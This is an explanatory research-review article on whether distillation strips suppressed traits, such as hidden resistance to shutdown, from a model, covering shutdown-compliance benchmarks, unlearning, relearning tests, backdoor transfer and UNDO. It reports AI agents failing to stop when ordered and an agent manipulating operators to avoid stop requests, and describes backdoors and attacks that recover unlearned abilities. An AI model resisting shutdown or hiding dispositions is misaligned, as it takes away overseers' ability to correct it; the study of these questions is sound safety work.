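# Distilling a deferent AI model into fresh weights: what is left behind and what passes through

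## Deference, hidden resistance and distillation

Developers train large language models to stop when an operator tells them to and to accept correction, then test whether the training worked. If a model passes every test, the training may have removed any disposition to resist or only suppressed it. Distillation, in which developers train one model to reproduce another's outputs, bears on this question because the new model learns from those outputs without copying the original's inner workings. A suppressed disposition might therefore be left behind, but it might also pass to the new model.

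Tests of whether models stop when told to have become fairly thorough. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) took recorded work sessions of software agents, cut each one off at some point, inserted a request to stop and recorded what the model did next. Each model could check the request's signature to tell an operator's order from a forgery. Across 63,000 trials with seven models, the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B did worst, failing to comply in 11.7% of trials on one set of command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of trials in any setting.

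Those low rates depend on the set-up. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Fable 5's rate on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23.0%. Part of that rise may be caution about unverified orders, since the same model stopped for only one of 32 forged requests planted in files it was reading. Biyani and colleagues also note that their method would score an agent as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never sending a stop request, and that the trials cover only goals supplied by the prompt, not goals a model acquired in training.

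Deference here means accepting correction, instruction and shutdown from authorized overseers. An older term for nearly the same thing is corrigibility. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the term to a system that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" even though rational agents have default incentives to do otherwise. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, the core requirement is that a model leave its legitimate overseers able to correct, retrain or shut it down. This falls short of blind obedience because the model may object openly, and it should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Resistance might arise because many partly learned goals give a system an incentive to avoid further changes to its goals,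 as Hudson (2025) notes in *Corrigibility Transformation*.

Hidden resistance is a tendency to oppose oversight that remains after training has stopped the model from showing it. Suppose an agent is partway through reorganizing a company's files when the operator writes "stop now". Before safety training, the agent kept moving files because the job was nearly done. The developer then trains it on examples of stopping until it stops every time. This training may have removed whatever led the agent to carry on, or it may have only added a reliable reaction to words like "stop". In the second case, the old tendency could resurface if the order came in an unfamiliar form or if later training weakened that reaction.

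Suppression means that a behavior no longer appears, while removal means that the structure behind it is gone. Most of the evidence on the difference comes from unlearning, a family of methods for making a model lose particular knowledge or abilities. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classifies most gradient-based unlearning methods as suppression and describes an intermediate state in which the knowledge is weakened but still partly recoverable. Applying this evidence to dispositions relies on the natural assumption that they behave like knowledge in this respect.

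### How distillation works

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands of them, and a sampling procedure picks one. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer runs the teacher on a set of prompts and measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's outputs. The developer then slightly adjusts the student's weights, the numbers inside the network, to shrink the gap, and repeats the process many times.

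In hard-label distillation, the student learns from text the teacher wrote, so each position supplies only the token the teacher produced. In soft-label distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The student can also write the text itself while the teacher scores every position, which is called on-policy distillation. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses this method for its soft-label experiments.

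The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write *q* for the teacher's probabilities at some position and *p* for the student's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{v} q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The formula sums one term for each token *v* in the vocabulary: the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows large when the student gives little probability to a token with a high teacher probability. Training averages this sum over all positions in the text. With a hard label, *q* puts all its probability on one token, and the formula reduces to the negative logarithm of the student's probability for that token.

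This order of *q* and *p* gives the forward KL divergence. Tang and colleagues mostly swap the two to get the reverse KL divergence, which mainly penalizes a student for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

A vocabulary of three words is enough to show what soft labels add. An operator has just told an agent to stop, and two possible teachers assign these probabilities to the first word of the reply:

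| Next word | Teacher A | Teacher B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Finishing | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Refusing | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Both teachers will usually write "Stopping". If that word is the hard label, a student that already matches teacher A has a loss of −ln 0.90, or about 0.105, whichever teacher wrote it. With soft labels, the same student has a loss of zero against teacher A. Against teacher B, the "Stopping" term is zero and the other two terms add up to 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.09) + 0.09 × ln(0.09/0.01), or about 0.176, so training will push the student away from "Finishing" and toward "Refusing".

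Enough sampled text would reveal the same difference, since teacher B writes "Refusing" about nine times in a hundred and teacher A once. But a given context seldom comes up a hundred times, and a developer who filtered refusals out of the training text would remove that evidence. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) makes the general point that distillation trains a student to copy the teacher's relative preferences among the alternatives as well as its top prediction.

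### Where the student starts

A student with fresh weights, drawn at random, has no abilities before distillation begins, so it has to learn everything, including grammar, facts and reasoning. That takes text on the scale of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict ordinary documents. Lu and Liu trained students of 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each and generally got better results from mixing the teacher's signal with ordinary next-token prediction than from the teacher's signal alone. According to *KDFP* (2026), a study of distillation methods, pretraining a student in full is infeasible in many modern settings, and students with fewer layers than the teacher performed very poorly on the smaller training budgets it covers.

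A developer can instead use a separately pretrained model as the student, one that the developer or someone else trained from a different random start. Such a student writes fluent text from the first step, though its internal activations often do not line up with the teacher's. The student's existing skill matters a good deal. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026), students based on Llama 3.1 8B that had first received ordinary fine-tuning beat students taken straight from pretraining at most data sizes, though the gap narrowed as the data grew toward 939,000 examples.

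In current practice, teacher and student usually descend from the same pretrained model. A developer pretrains one model, makes copies, trains each copy intensively on one kind of task, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers), and then distills these specialists back into their common ancestor. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as increasingly common at the frontier. The paper uses six specialists trained from one checkpoint. Before distillation, the checkpoint and its specialists already agreed on roughly 69% to 86% of their 32 most likely next tokens, depending on the task. After only 164 updates and a refinement stage of 10 more, the student had recovered 97.0% of the specialists' average gain.

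In that recipe, Liang and colleagues started their student from an average of the bare checkpoint's weights and those of all six specialists. This matters for hidden resistance because the student held a share of its teachers' weights before it had learned anything from their outputs.

The AI safety organization Redwood Research similarly says in its post *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* that distilling the results of reinforcement learning back into the original base model takes very little compute compared with the reinforcement learning itself. It is much less sure about pretraining, where it expects distillation to take less compute than the original run but does not know whether one fifth of the compute would be enough to reproduce a base model as good as GPT-4.5.

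Developers already use distillation to transfer safety training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an "alignment expert", trained for helpfulness, safety and conversational behavior, and an "agentic expert", trained for reasoning and tool use. The developers merged the two into one student by on-policy distillation.

A student can match its teacher closely on the training prompts and still differ from it elsewhere. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, distilled mathematics specialists back into the 8-billion-parameter model they came from. The students reached 97.10% of their teachers' scores on benchmarks close to the training material, but on harder competition problems they fell 10.78% below the model they had started from. The specialists had also got worse on those problems, which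 might explain the drop, but the students still fell 3.73% below their starting point when Wang and colleagues used a larger outside teacher that was better at them. These results concern mathematical skill, but if deference behaves likewise, a student's copying of its teacher's polite stopping on the distillation prompts is little evidence of how it will behave on unfamiliar ones, and its good record leaves open the same doubt as the teacher's did.

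### The relearning test

To check whether a model has lost an unwanted behavior or is only suppressing it, researchers mainly use the relearning test. They take a model that no longer shows the behavior, fine-tune it briefly on examples of that behavior, and track how fast it returns. Each training step changes the weights only slightly, so a few steps can uncover an ability that is already there but should not be able to build one that originally took a large body of text to learn. A quick return therefore suggests suppression. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, run the fine-tuning at several learning rates (step sizes) and count the strongest recovery, so that a badly chosen rate cannot hide an ability the model still has.

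Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, argue that the number of training steps a model needs to relearn information cannot by itself show whether the information was hidden or removed. The common remedy is to compare the model with an oracle, a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material. If the suppressed model relearns much faster than the oracle, something was left in its weights. In an extreme case from *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a model that had been edited to stop it reciting a memorized secret produced the secret again after one training step, while the unedited model took two steps to reach the same confidence.

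Deeb and Roger propose another standard, under which training has removed a fact only if the resulting weights would be the same had the fact been different, for example if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. To test this, they make a model unlearn a batch of unrelated facts, retrain it on some of them, and ask it about the rest. Learning the date of one event does not reveal the date of another, so any other dates the model recovers must still have been in the weights. For facts from pretraining, retraining restored at least 88% of the original accuracy with every unlearning method they examined.

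Resistance to shutdown is harder to split into separate parts. A model retrained to ignore one kind of stop order will probably ignore other kinds too, whether or not it had a hidden disposition to resist, because the retraining itself teaches the general habit. Comparing the model with an oracle model looks like a better test, but it requires a model that never had the resistance.

Slow relearning is weaker evidence that information is gone than fast relearning is that it remains. As Deeb and Roger note, some methods aim to make fine-tuning itself harder, and a model treated that way could pass a relearning test with the information still in its weights. The result can also depend on the data. In *UNO* (2025), which applies unlearning to image generators, every unlearned model recovered less of the forgotten class than the oracle did on handwritten digits and more than the oracle did on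 photographs of faces, though each figure rests on a single run. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content even after fine-tuning on harmless text that does not contain it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, however, fine-tuning on ordinary background text did not bring back the secret.

Distillation might produce a student without the traits that training only suppressed in its teacher. Redwood Research notes that a developer can choose which of the teacher's outputs the student sees and discard the bad ones. It also warns that the outputs might hold enough information about the teacher for training to rebuild a similar internal structure in the student, even if no single output shows misbehavior. Lee and colleagues found that a student with fresh weights, trained on the outputs of a suppressed model, takes on the wanted behavior but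 not the suppressed capabilities. However, research on subliminal learning, which *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarizes, has found that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data semantically unrelated to that trait, most consistently when both descend from the same model.

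## Distilling an unlearned model into random weights

Most unlearning methods fine-tune a trained model until its outputs resemble those of an oracle model. Lee and colleagues asked whether matching the oracle's outputs perfectly would also remove the underlying ability. They pretrained small models from scratch, so they knew what data each one had been trained on.

### Matching an oracle

For the language version of the experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on 2 billion tokens, half from English web documents and half from Korean ones, with Korean standing in for an unwanted capability. The oracle had the same architecture, a scaled-down version of Google's Gemma 2, but was trained only on the English half.

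The arithmetic version used a 300-million-parameter model and synthetic problems mixed with ordinary English text. Some problems were bare equations and others were short stories about marbles or cookies. The goal was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The oracle was trained on extra English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

The paper calls the model that trained on everything the reference model. Two students learned to imitate the oracle. One began as a copy of the reference model, so it could already predict Korean text (or multiply), and the other began from random weights. Both learned by soft-label distillation on the full mixture, including the Korean text, where they copied the oracle's poor guesses. The KL divergence from the oracle fell close to zero for both students.

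By then, the outputs of the two students and the oracle were nearly indistinguishable. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three on the unwanted material for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens in the language version and 2 million in the arithmetic one. They repeated this at ten learning rates, from one millionth to one thousandth, and measured performance every five steps. The student that began as a copy of the reference model quickly relearned Korean or multiplication, while the student that began from random weights relearned at about the oracle's pace. The same pattern appeared at every learning rate and in the worst case across all of them.

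The oracle had no Korean ability to pass on, so the copy's head start must have come from its initial weights. Training changed nearly everything about the copy's outputs but left that ability in place.

A network with only two weights shows how networks with the same outputs can relearn a task at different speeds. Let the output be $a \cdot b \cdot x$ for an input $x$, where $a$ represents machinery the network built in pretraining and $b$ represents the connection from that machinery to the output. In one network, unlearning has cut the connection but left the machinery, so $a = 5$ and $b = 0$. Another network never learned the task and has $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0$. Both output zero for every input.

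We now train each network by gradient descent to output 1 when $x = 1$, with half the squared error as the loss. The first step, at learning rate $\eta$, raises $b$ by $\eta a$ and therefore the output by $\eta a^2$. That is $25\eta$ for the first network and $0.01\eta$ for the second, a 2,500-fold difference, even though the two networks behaved identically before this step.

Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, gives much the same account of full-sized models in a later personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. He writes that fine-tuning takes the easiest route, which is to reconnect the suppressed behavior to structure still in the model. He says this fits the evidence from unlearning research, but he has no formal argument for why it must be so.

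Other researchers have since found related problems with judging removal by outputs. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) taught models invented facts and built a matched oracle for each by repeating its training without those facts. Researchers commonly score an unlearned model by how close its outputs come to the oracle's, and the study found that a model can score better because of knowledge it still holds. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) warns that a model can pass tests of its outputs while recoverable traces remain in its internal representations, and recommends comparing those representations with a retrained model's.

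The two-weight network also shows a weakness in the relearning test. Raising $a$ from 0.1 to 5 in the second network while leaving $b$ at zero changes no outputs and teaches the network nothing, but makes its first step of relearning 2,500 times faster. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in real language models after rescaling the query and key weights, which together determine how strongly each token attends to the others. After rescaling by a factor of 8, a model pretrained on filtered data reached 69.3% training accuracy within 293 updates, against 68.9% for an unfiltered model without rescaling. Changing the unfiltered model's parameterization likewise easily gave it the filtered model's apparent resistance.

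It is hard to say how far this undercuts oracle matching. Lee and colleagues trained all their models in the ordinary way and did not rescale any of them to win a comparison. Still, the copy of the reference model had trained for longer than the other two, which may have left its weights at a different scale. The sweep over learning rates does not rule this out, because a higher learning rate speeds up changes to all the weights together, while rescaling favors some over others. The gap appeared in two quite different domains, and stored ability seems the likelier explanation for most of it. Someone determined to restore the ability could presumably rescale a fresh student too, so its slow relearning is better evidence about what ordinary fine-tuning would do than about what a skilled attacker could do.

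### Three ways to suppress an ability

A developer who wants to remove an ability has no oracle to imitate, since a developer who had one would simply deploy it. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the oracle with an ordinary unlearned model. They made these models with three methods: Gradient Difference (GradDiff), Maximizing Entropy (MaxEnt) and Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Each method minimizes the sum of two terms, one computed on examples of the unwanted ability (the forget set) and one on examples of abilities to keep (the retain set).

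| Method | Objective | Term for the forget set | Term for the retain set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GradDiff | $-L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$ | Raises the loss on the actual next token | Lowers the loss on the actual next token |
| MaxEnt | $L_{\text{uniform}} + L_{\text{retain}}$ | Pushes the predictions toward equal probability for every token | Lowers the loss on the actual next token |
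| RMU | $L_{\text{misdirect}} + L_{\text{preserve}}$ | Pushes activations in chosen layers toward a random direction | Keeps activations close to the original model's |

The first two rows use cross-entropy loss, the same negative logarithm that a student minimizes on hard labels. In the third row, both terms are mean squared errors between activations, so RMU does not use the model's predictions.

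MaxEnt raised the reference model's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 in 100 steps, while the loss on English barely moved, from 4.94 to 4.99. The Gemma vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.45. After MaxEnt, the model's loss on Korean was therefore almost exactly at the level of blind guessing.

GradDiff raised the Korean loss above 30 at all eight learning rates that Lee and colleagues tried. A loss of 30 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of around one in ten trillion, far below what ignorance would produce. To avoid the right answer so consistently, the model must still contain information about what it is. RMU did more collateral damage, raising the English loss to at least 5.46 at every learning rate.

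All three methods need examples labeled as wanted or unwanted. The labeled examples came to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

### From a suppressed teacher to a fresh student

Lee and colleagues call the full procedure Unlearn-and-Distill. For each unlearned model, they trained a randomly initialized student of the same architecture to match its probabilities, using the forward KL divergence. The student trained on the reference model's pretraining text, with the Korean documents and multiplication problems left in and nothing labeled, for as many updates as pretraining had taken.

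In ordinary pretraining, a model learns Korean from a Korean sentence because the target at each position is the word that follows. Here the target was instead the teacher's prediction. With a MaxEnt teacher, a Korean sentence trained the student to spread its guesses almost evenly over the vocabulary, while an English sentence trained it to match the teacher's English predictions, which were mostly good.

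Lee and colleagues then ran the same 500-step relearning test on the unlearned models, the distilled students and the oracles. With all three methods and in both domains, the distilled student regained the unwanted ability more slowly than its teacher, both on average over learning rates and in the worst case. Some students' relearning curves lay close to the oracle's.

The best result to expect from this test is that the unlearned ability returns slowly. In an online discussion of the paper, a co-author said that even the arithmetic oracle, which had never seen a multiplication or division problem before the test, reached about 50% accuracy on such problems under the strongest fine-tuning.

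The poorest result came from RMU on arithmetic. The reference model solved 87.5% of addition and subtraction problems and about 87% of multiplication and division problems. MaxEnt brought these to 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher ended at 62% and 6.8%, so it lost more of the addition and subtraction it was meant to keep, and also retained more of the multiplication and division it was meant to lose. Its student still relearned more slowly than the RMU teacher, but fell well short of the other methods' students.

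Tuning the learning rate did not make RMU work well here. At a lower rate, the model kept 76% accuracy on addition and subtraction but also 23% on multiplication and division, which it was meant to unlearn. A higher rate cut accuracy on multiplication and division to 2.5%, but also reduced accuracy on addition and subtraction to 44%.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's unfavorable trade-off. A teacher that still gets one multiplication in fifteen right plausibly also gives slightly more probability to the right answer on many problems it gets wrong. Soft labels would pass this extra probability to the student at every position of every problem. The comparison cannot isolate this effect, though, because the RMU teacher was also worse at addition, and a student with weaker arithmetic overall might relearn differently.

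Attackers could also exploit such leftovers. *Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships* (2025) describes an attack on image classifiers that have unlearned some of their training images. The attacker has the unlearned classifier label a set of images, treats those labels as noisy but informative, and distills them into a student to recover the classes of the forgotten images. The attack depends on the unlearned classifier's outputs still carrying some trace of what it was supposed to forget.

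### Why hidden structure stays behind

Distillation changes a student's weights only in response to the gap between the student's predictions and the teacher's. If two teachers gave the same probabilities on every distillation prompt, a student that started from the same random weights and saw the text in the same order would end up identical under either teacher, however much the teachers differed internally. An oracle and a perfectly suppressed model would be such a pair. The oracle-matching experiment showed that a fresh student of the oracle relearns like the oracle, so a fresh student of a perfectly suppressed model should too.

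Real unlearned models are not perfect in this sense. On Korean text, a MaxEnt teacher predicts almost uniformly, while the oracle makes the uneven predictions of a model trained only on English. But neither set of predictions contains much information about Korean, and that seems to be what matters for distillation.

The argument does not apply to a student that shares the teacher's lineage. Even if the teacher's outputs never transmit the hidden structure, such a student may already have it from its initial weights. The copy of the reference model in oracle matching was such a student.

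Bruce Lee's essay adds a more speculative reason to expect distillation to leave hidden abilities behind. Neural networks mostly interpolate within the range of their training data. A fresh student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so if these contain only acceptable behavior, the student would have to extrapolate to reach the hidden ability. Lee suggests that the same reasoning could apply to a model that merely acts aligned. That extension assumes that hidden traits cannot pass between models with different starting weights, which later experiments have challenged.

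All of this depends on the teacher's outputs showing no sign of the ability on any distillation prompt. A behavior that appears only rarely might escape the developer's notice and still reach the student. The closest evidence comes from backdoors, which are behaviors that someone trains a model to show when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), the backdoored teachers refused almost every request that contained the trigger. Students inherited little of this behavior when they learned from text the teachers had written, but could inherit substantially more when they learned from the teachers' probabilities. The study concludes that developers should not rely on distillation to keep a teacher's hidden properties out of its students.

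*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) tested whether such a student copies its backdoor from the teacher or learns it from triggered examples that happen to be in the distillation data. The study planted backdoors in teachers from three model families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3) and distilled each into a smaller model of the same family, using 3,000 prompts, 5% of which carried the trigger. It scored each model by its refusal rate on the exact trigger minus its average refusal rate on control prompts. In the Qwen family, which had the smallest student, the teacher was essential to the student acquiring the backdoor, and most of the teacher's contribution came through the text it wrote.

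These findings are compatible with Lee and colleagues', because a backdoored teacher does show the behavior whenever the trigger appears. The students also differed. Those in *Inherited or Learned?* must have been pretrained, since 3,000 prompts could not teach a random network to write. The backdoor studies add that the behavior can be visible in only a small share of the teacher's outputs. In *Inherited or Learned?*, only 150 prompts carried the trigger, and a developer who did not know the trigger would have had no reason to pick them out. If the distillation data had contained no triggered prompts, the student would have had much less to copy.

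They also make the Unlearn-and-Distill result more impressive. Lee and colleagues trained their students on full probabilities, which passed on more of a backdoor than text did, and the students still did not acquire most of the unwanted ability.

### Is this data filtering by another route?

Fabien Roger, who devised the unlearning test based on unrelated facts with Aghyad Deeb, questioned whether Unlearn-and-Distill is a new idea. In the online discussion, Roger argued that a model unlearned with RMU roughly produces noise on text that looks harmful and otherwise behaves like the original model, so distilling it would amount to using it as a classifier to filter the training data. A developer could do the same thing directly by training a classifier on the small labeled set, running it over the pretraining text, and distilling the original model while either skipping the flagged tokens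 or giving them noise as their target. On this view, the main advantage of Unlearn-and-Distill is that one model serves as both classifier and teacher, which saves about half the compute, and Roger thought there were better ways to save it.

One of the authors replied that unlearning used labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it. The author added that a developer who filters must predict which documents will produce a harmful ability, and some abilities come from combinations of documents that look harmless individually. With unlearning, the developer can test the suppressed model and adjust it until its behavior is satisfactory before distilling it.

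Roger answered that a classifier also needs only a small labeled set before it can label everything else automatically, and that trying several classifiers is cheap. He seems to be right about labeling cost, which is large only if people, or something about as expensive, must judge the whole corpus. The argument about timing is stronger, because a developer can observe what a suppressed model does but has to guess what a model trained on filtered data will do.

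They also disagreed about whether small differences in predictions on harmless text matter much. If a suppressed model predicts harmless text exactly as the original does, its student learns whatever those predictions reveal, just as a student would under filtering. Addie Foote, another author, suspected that small differences matter a good deal, but her team had not tested this. Roger was only about 60% confident in the opposite view.

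If Roger is right, evidence about filtering is also evidence about Unlearn-and-Distill, and some of it comes from larger models than those Lee and colleagues pretrained from scratch. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical material from pretraining, then fine-tuned the models on medical text to see how quickly they regained medical ability. It compared them with models that had received RMU after ordinary pretraining. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the ability took 1.5 times as many tokens after filtering out whole documents as after RMU. It took 3 times as many when the medical tokens stayed in the text but did not count toward the loss, and 13 times as many when the filter removed those tokens. Filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size.

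A student with a MaxEnt teacher is closest to the middle case, because it processes the Korean text but learns almost nothing from it. This suggests that also deleting unwanted passages from the distillation text might strengthen the result, if someone can find them.

Filtering struggles to find them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes Selective Gradient Masking, which confines the unwanted knowledge to designated parameters during pretraining and tolerates labeling errors. In two experiments, one on synthetic bilingual data and one on removing biology learned from Wikipedia, it gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing the unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest. It also resisted adversarial fine-tuning, unlike unlearning done after pretraining.

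The method uses extra compute and, as Bruce Lee writes of such approaches in general in an essay, requires the developer to choose what might need removing before training starts. Unlearn-and-Distill can be applied to a finished model, even if the problem was discovered only after training. But the students in these experiments needed as many updates as pretraining had taken, so Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the compute by damaging a model's weights only partly before distilling.

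## Refreshing only part of the weights, and what a teacher's predictions leak

Lee and colleagues call the cheaper procedure UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The developer suppresses the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then makes a copy of the suppressed model and damages it by shrinking its weights and adding random noise. The undamaged suppressed model serves as the teacher, and distillation repairs the damaged copy. The student therefore starts somewhere between the teacher's own weights and the fully random weights of Unlearn-and-Distill. The damage follows one formula:

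$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\,\beta\,N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ denotes the suppressed model's weights, and $N$ is random noise of the size normally used to initialize a new network. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to remove. The noise scale $\beta$ sets the size of the noise.

Take a single weight of 0.40, a random draw of −0.20, and $\beta = 0.1$, the value in most of the experiments:

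| α | Old part, (1 − α) × 0.40 | Random part, α × 0.1 × (−0.20) | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

With $\alpha = 0$ the student is an exact copy of its teacher. With $\alpha = 1$ it keeps nothing of the teacher's weights, and if $\beta$ is also 1, the result is ordinary random initialization. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the noise is tiny compared with what remains of the old weights, so the weights mostly shrink and the pattern among them largely survives.

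The two-weight network from the previous section, with pretrained machinery $a = 5$ and a cut connection $b = 0$, gives a rough idea of what shrinkage does. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and no noise, $a$ falls to 2 and $b$ stays at 0. The first relearning step then raises the output by $4\eta$, compared with $25\eta$ before the shrinkage and $0.01\eta$ for the network that never learned the task. So the shrunken network initially relearns about six times more slowly than it would have before the shrinkage, but still 400 times faster than the network that never learned the task. A real network also has to rebuild its wanted abilities during distillation, which may overwrite the old machinery or reuse it, and the two-weight network is too simple to show which.

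### What more damage buys

Lee and colleagues tried eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8 on the Korean and arithmetic models that they had suppressed with MaxEnt. They distilled each damaged model until it recovered at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the wanted ability, or until it had gone once through the pretraining data. Then they ran the relearning test and scored the result:

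$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearn}}}{P_{\text{filter}} - P_{\text{unlearn}}}$$

Each $P$ is a model's performance on the unwanted ability after relearning. $P_{\text{unlearn}}$ is for the model that only went through unlearning, and $P_{\text{filter}}$ is for the oracle, which trained on perfectly filtered data. Suppose that after relearning multiplication, the unlearning-only model reaches 90% accuracy, the oracle 50%, and the UNDO model 70%. The score is (70 − 90)/(50 − 90), or 0.5. A score of 0 means that the noise and distillation gave no improvement over unlearning alone, and a score of 1 that they did as well as filtering.

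The measure of compute is the number of training steps UNDO took divided by the number the oracle took. This slightly understates UNDO's relative compute, because distillation also requires running the teacher on every batch of text, which the step count leaves out.

Robustness and the compute needed to repair the student both rose with $\alpha$. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ slowed relearning noticeably. For arithmetic, $\alpha$ had to be at least 0.55 to give a meaningful gain. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of the filtered model with 60 to 80% of the compute of retraining.

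When Lee and colleagues varied the noise level $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1 at several values of $\alpha$, relearning speed depended mainly on $\alpha$. More noise helped at $\alpha = 0.1$, but at the other values of $\alpha$, a smaller $\beta$ typically did about as well as $\beta = 1$ or better. One author said in the online discussion that adding noise once seemed to allow faster repair than adding it in several smaller steps with the same total effect, though the team had not tested this thoroughly.

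They also compared UNDO, at $\alpha = 0.6$, with other methods designed to resist relearning. Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM) looks for weights where small changes make little difference to the loss. RepNoise scrambles the model's internal representations of the unwanted material. UNDIAL uses distillation without first damaging the weights. On Korean and arithmetic, SAM and RepNoise lost much of their protection as the relearning attack went from 40 steps to 500, while UNDO kept most of its. UNDIAL's case fits the oracle-matching experiment, in which a student that kept its pretrained weights also kept its hidden ability.

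### A test on a real model

Those models were small, and their developers had access to the whole pretraining corpus. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. The unwanted ability was knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, as measured by the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. They suppressed it with MaxEnt or RMU, shrank the weights with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$, and distilled on a mixture of web text, Wikipedia and synthetic conversations.

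The relearning attacks varied the data, the length of the passages and the learning rate, and some shrank the model's weights by a further 5% before fine-tuning. UNDO improved resistance in every configuration, for both suppression methods and both subjects. But the UNDO models scored 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam used to measure retained ability. Other methods reached a similar balance between general ability and resistance, so UNDO had no clear lead overall.

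More damage might have bought more resistance, but the model could not recover from it:

| α (with β = 0) | MMLU score after distillation |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

MMLU questions have four options, so 0.25 is what guessing would give. The same $\alpha$ of 0.6 had worked well on the small models.

Lee and colleagues attribute the Gemma result to too little distillation. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the Korean and arithmetic students needed about 35% and 20% of their pretraining corpora to recover. Gemma-2-2B had trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the team had the compute to distill on only 300 million, or 0.015%. Even 20% would be 400 billion tokens, over 1,300 times what Gemma got. The explanation is plausible, and a company with its own corpus and hardware could test it. Until someone does, the evidence that partial refreshing beats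 other methods comes from models of 100 and 300 million parameters.

### The argument over cost

Fabien Roger found these results underwhelming. Roger had hoped that 1% of pretraining compute would be enough for near-perfect robustness, but even half of filtering's robustness took about 30% of the compute of training from scratch, which Roger called "brutally expensive". Roger thought that at half the compute of retraining, a developer might as well distill into fresh weights, which gives more protection and puts less of an expensive run at risk.

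The authors replied that the percentages were useful for comparing noise levels and weren't meant as firm estimates of what a large developer would pay. Developers may have faster ways to distill or might distill into a smaller model, and the added cost is lower for the many who distill anyway. The relearning attack was also very strong. Before UNDO, developers had no way to get part of filtering's robustness for part of its cost.

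The experiment itself may account for part of the high compute use. Full distillation had used about as much compute as training the filtered model, which surprised people on both sides of the discussion, one of whom had expected nearer 10%. An author suggested two possible causes. The team had not adjusted the temperature, which controls how flat the teacher's probabilities are, and it may have undertrained the original models, which would make pretraining appear to need less compute than it does. If distillation can run on a tenth of the compute of pretraining, UNDO's figures would look much better. Roger also granted that a low-compute UNDO run could be a useful rehearsal before a full distillation.

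Both sides liked adding the noise to the weights that matter most to the unwanted ability. One author expected this to work for isolated facts, which interpretability research has often traced to particular parts of a network, but to work poorly for something like deception, which draws on several abilities at once. A disposition to resist oversight seems more like deception than like an isolated fact.

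Bruce Lee's later essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, is more pessimistic than the paper about how much compute robust removal takes. Lee argues that robust removal requires enough damage to the weights, and that the amount probably depends on the model's size, its training time and the ability in question. Even enough damage doesn't guarantee robust removal, so a developer would still have to run the relearning test afterwards. Lee suspects that no method applied after training will be robust and also use little compute, because the compute needed depends on how much learned structure has to change.

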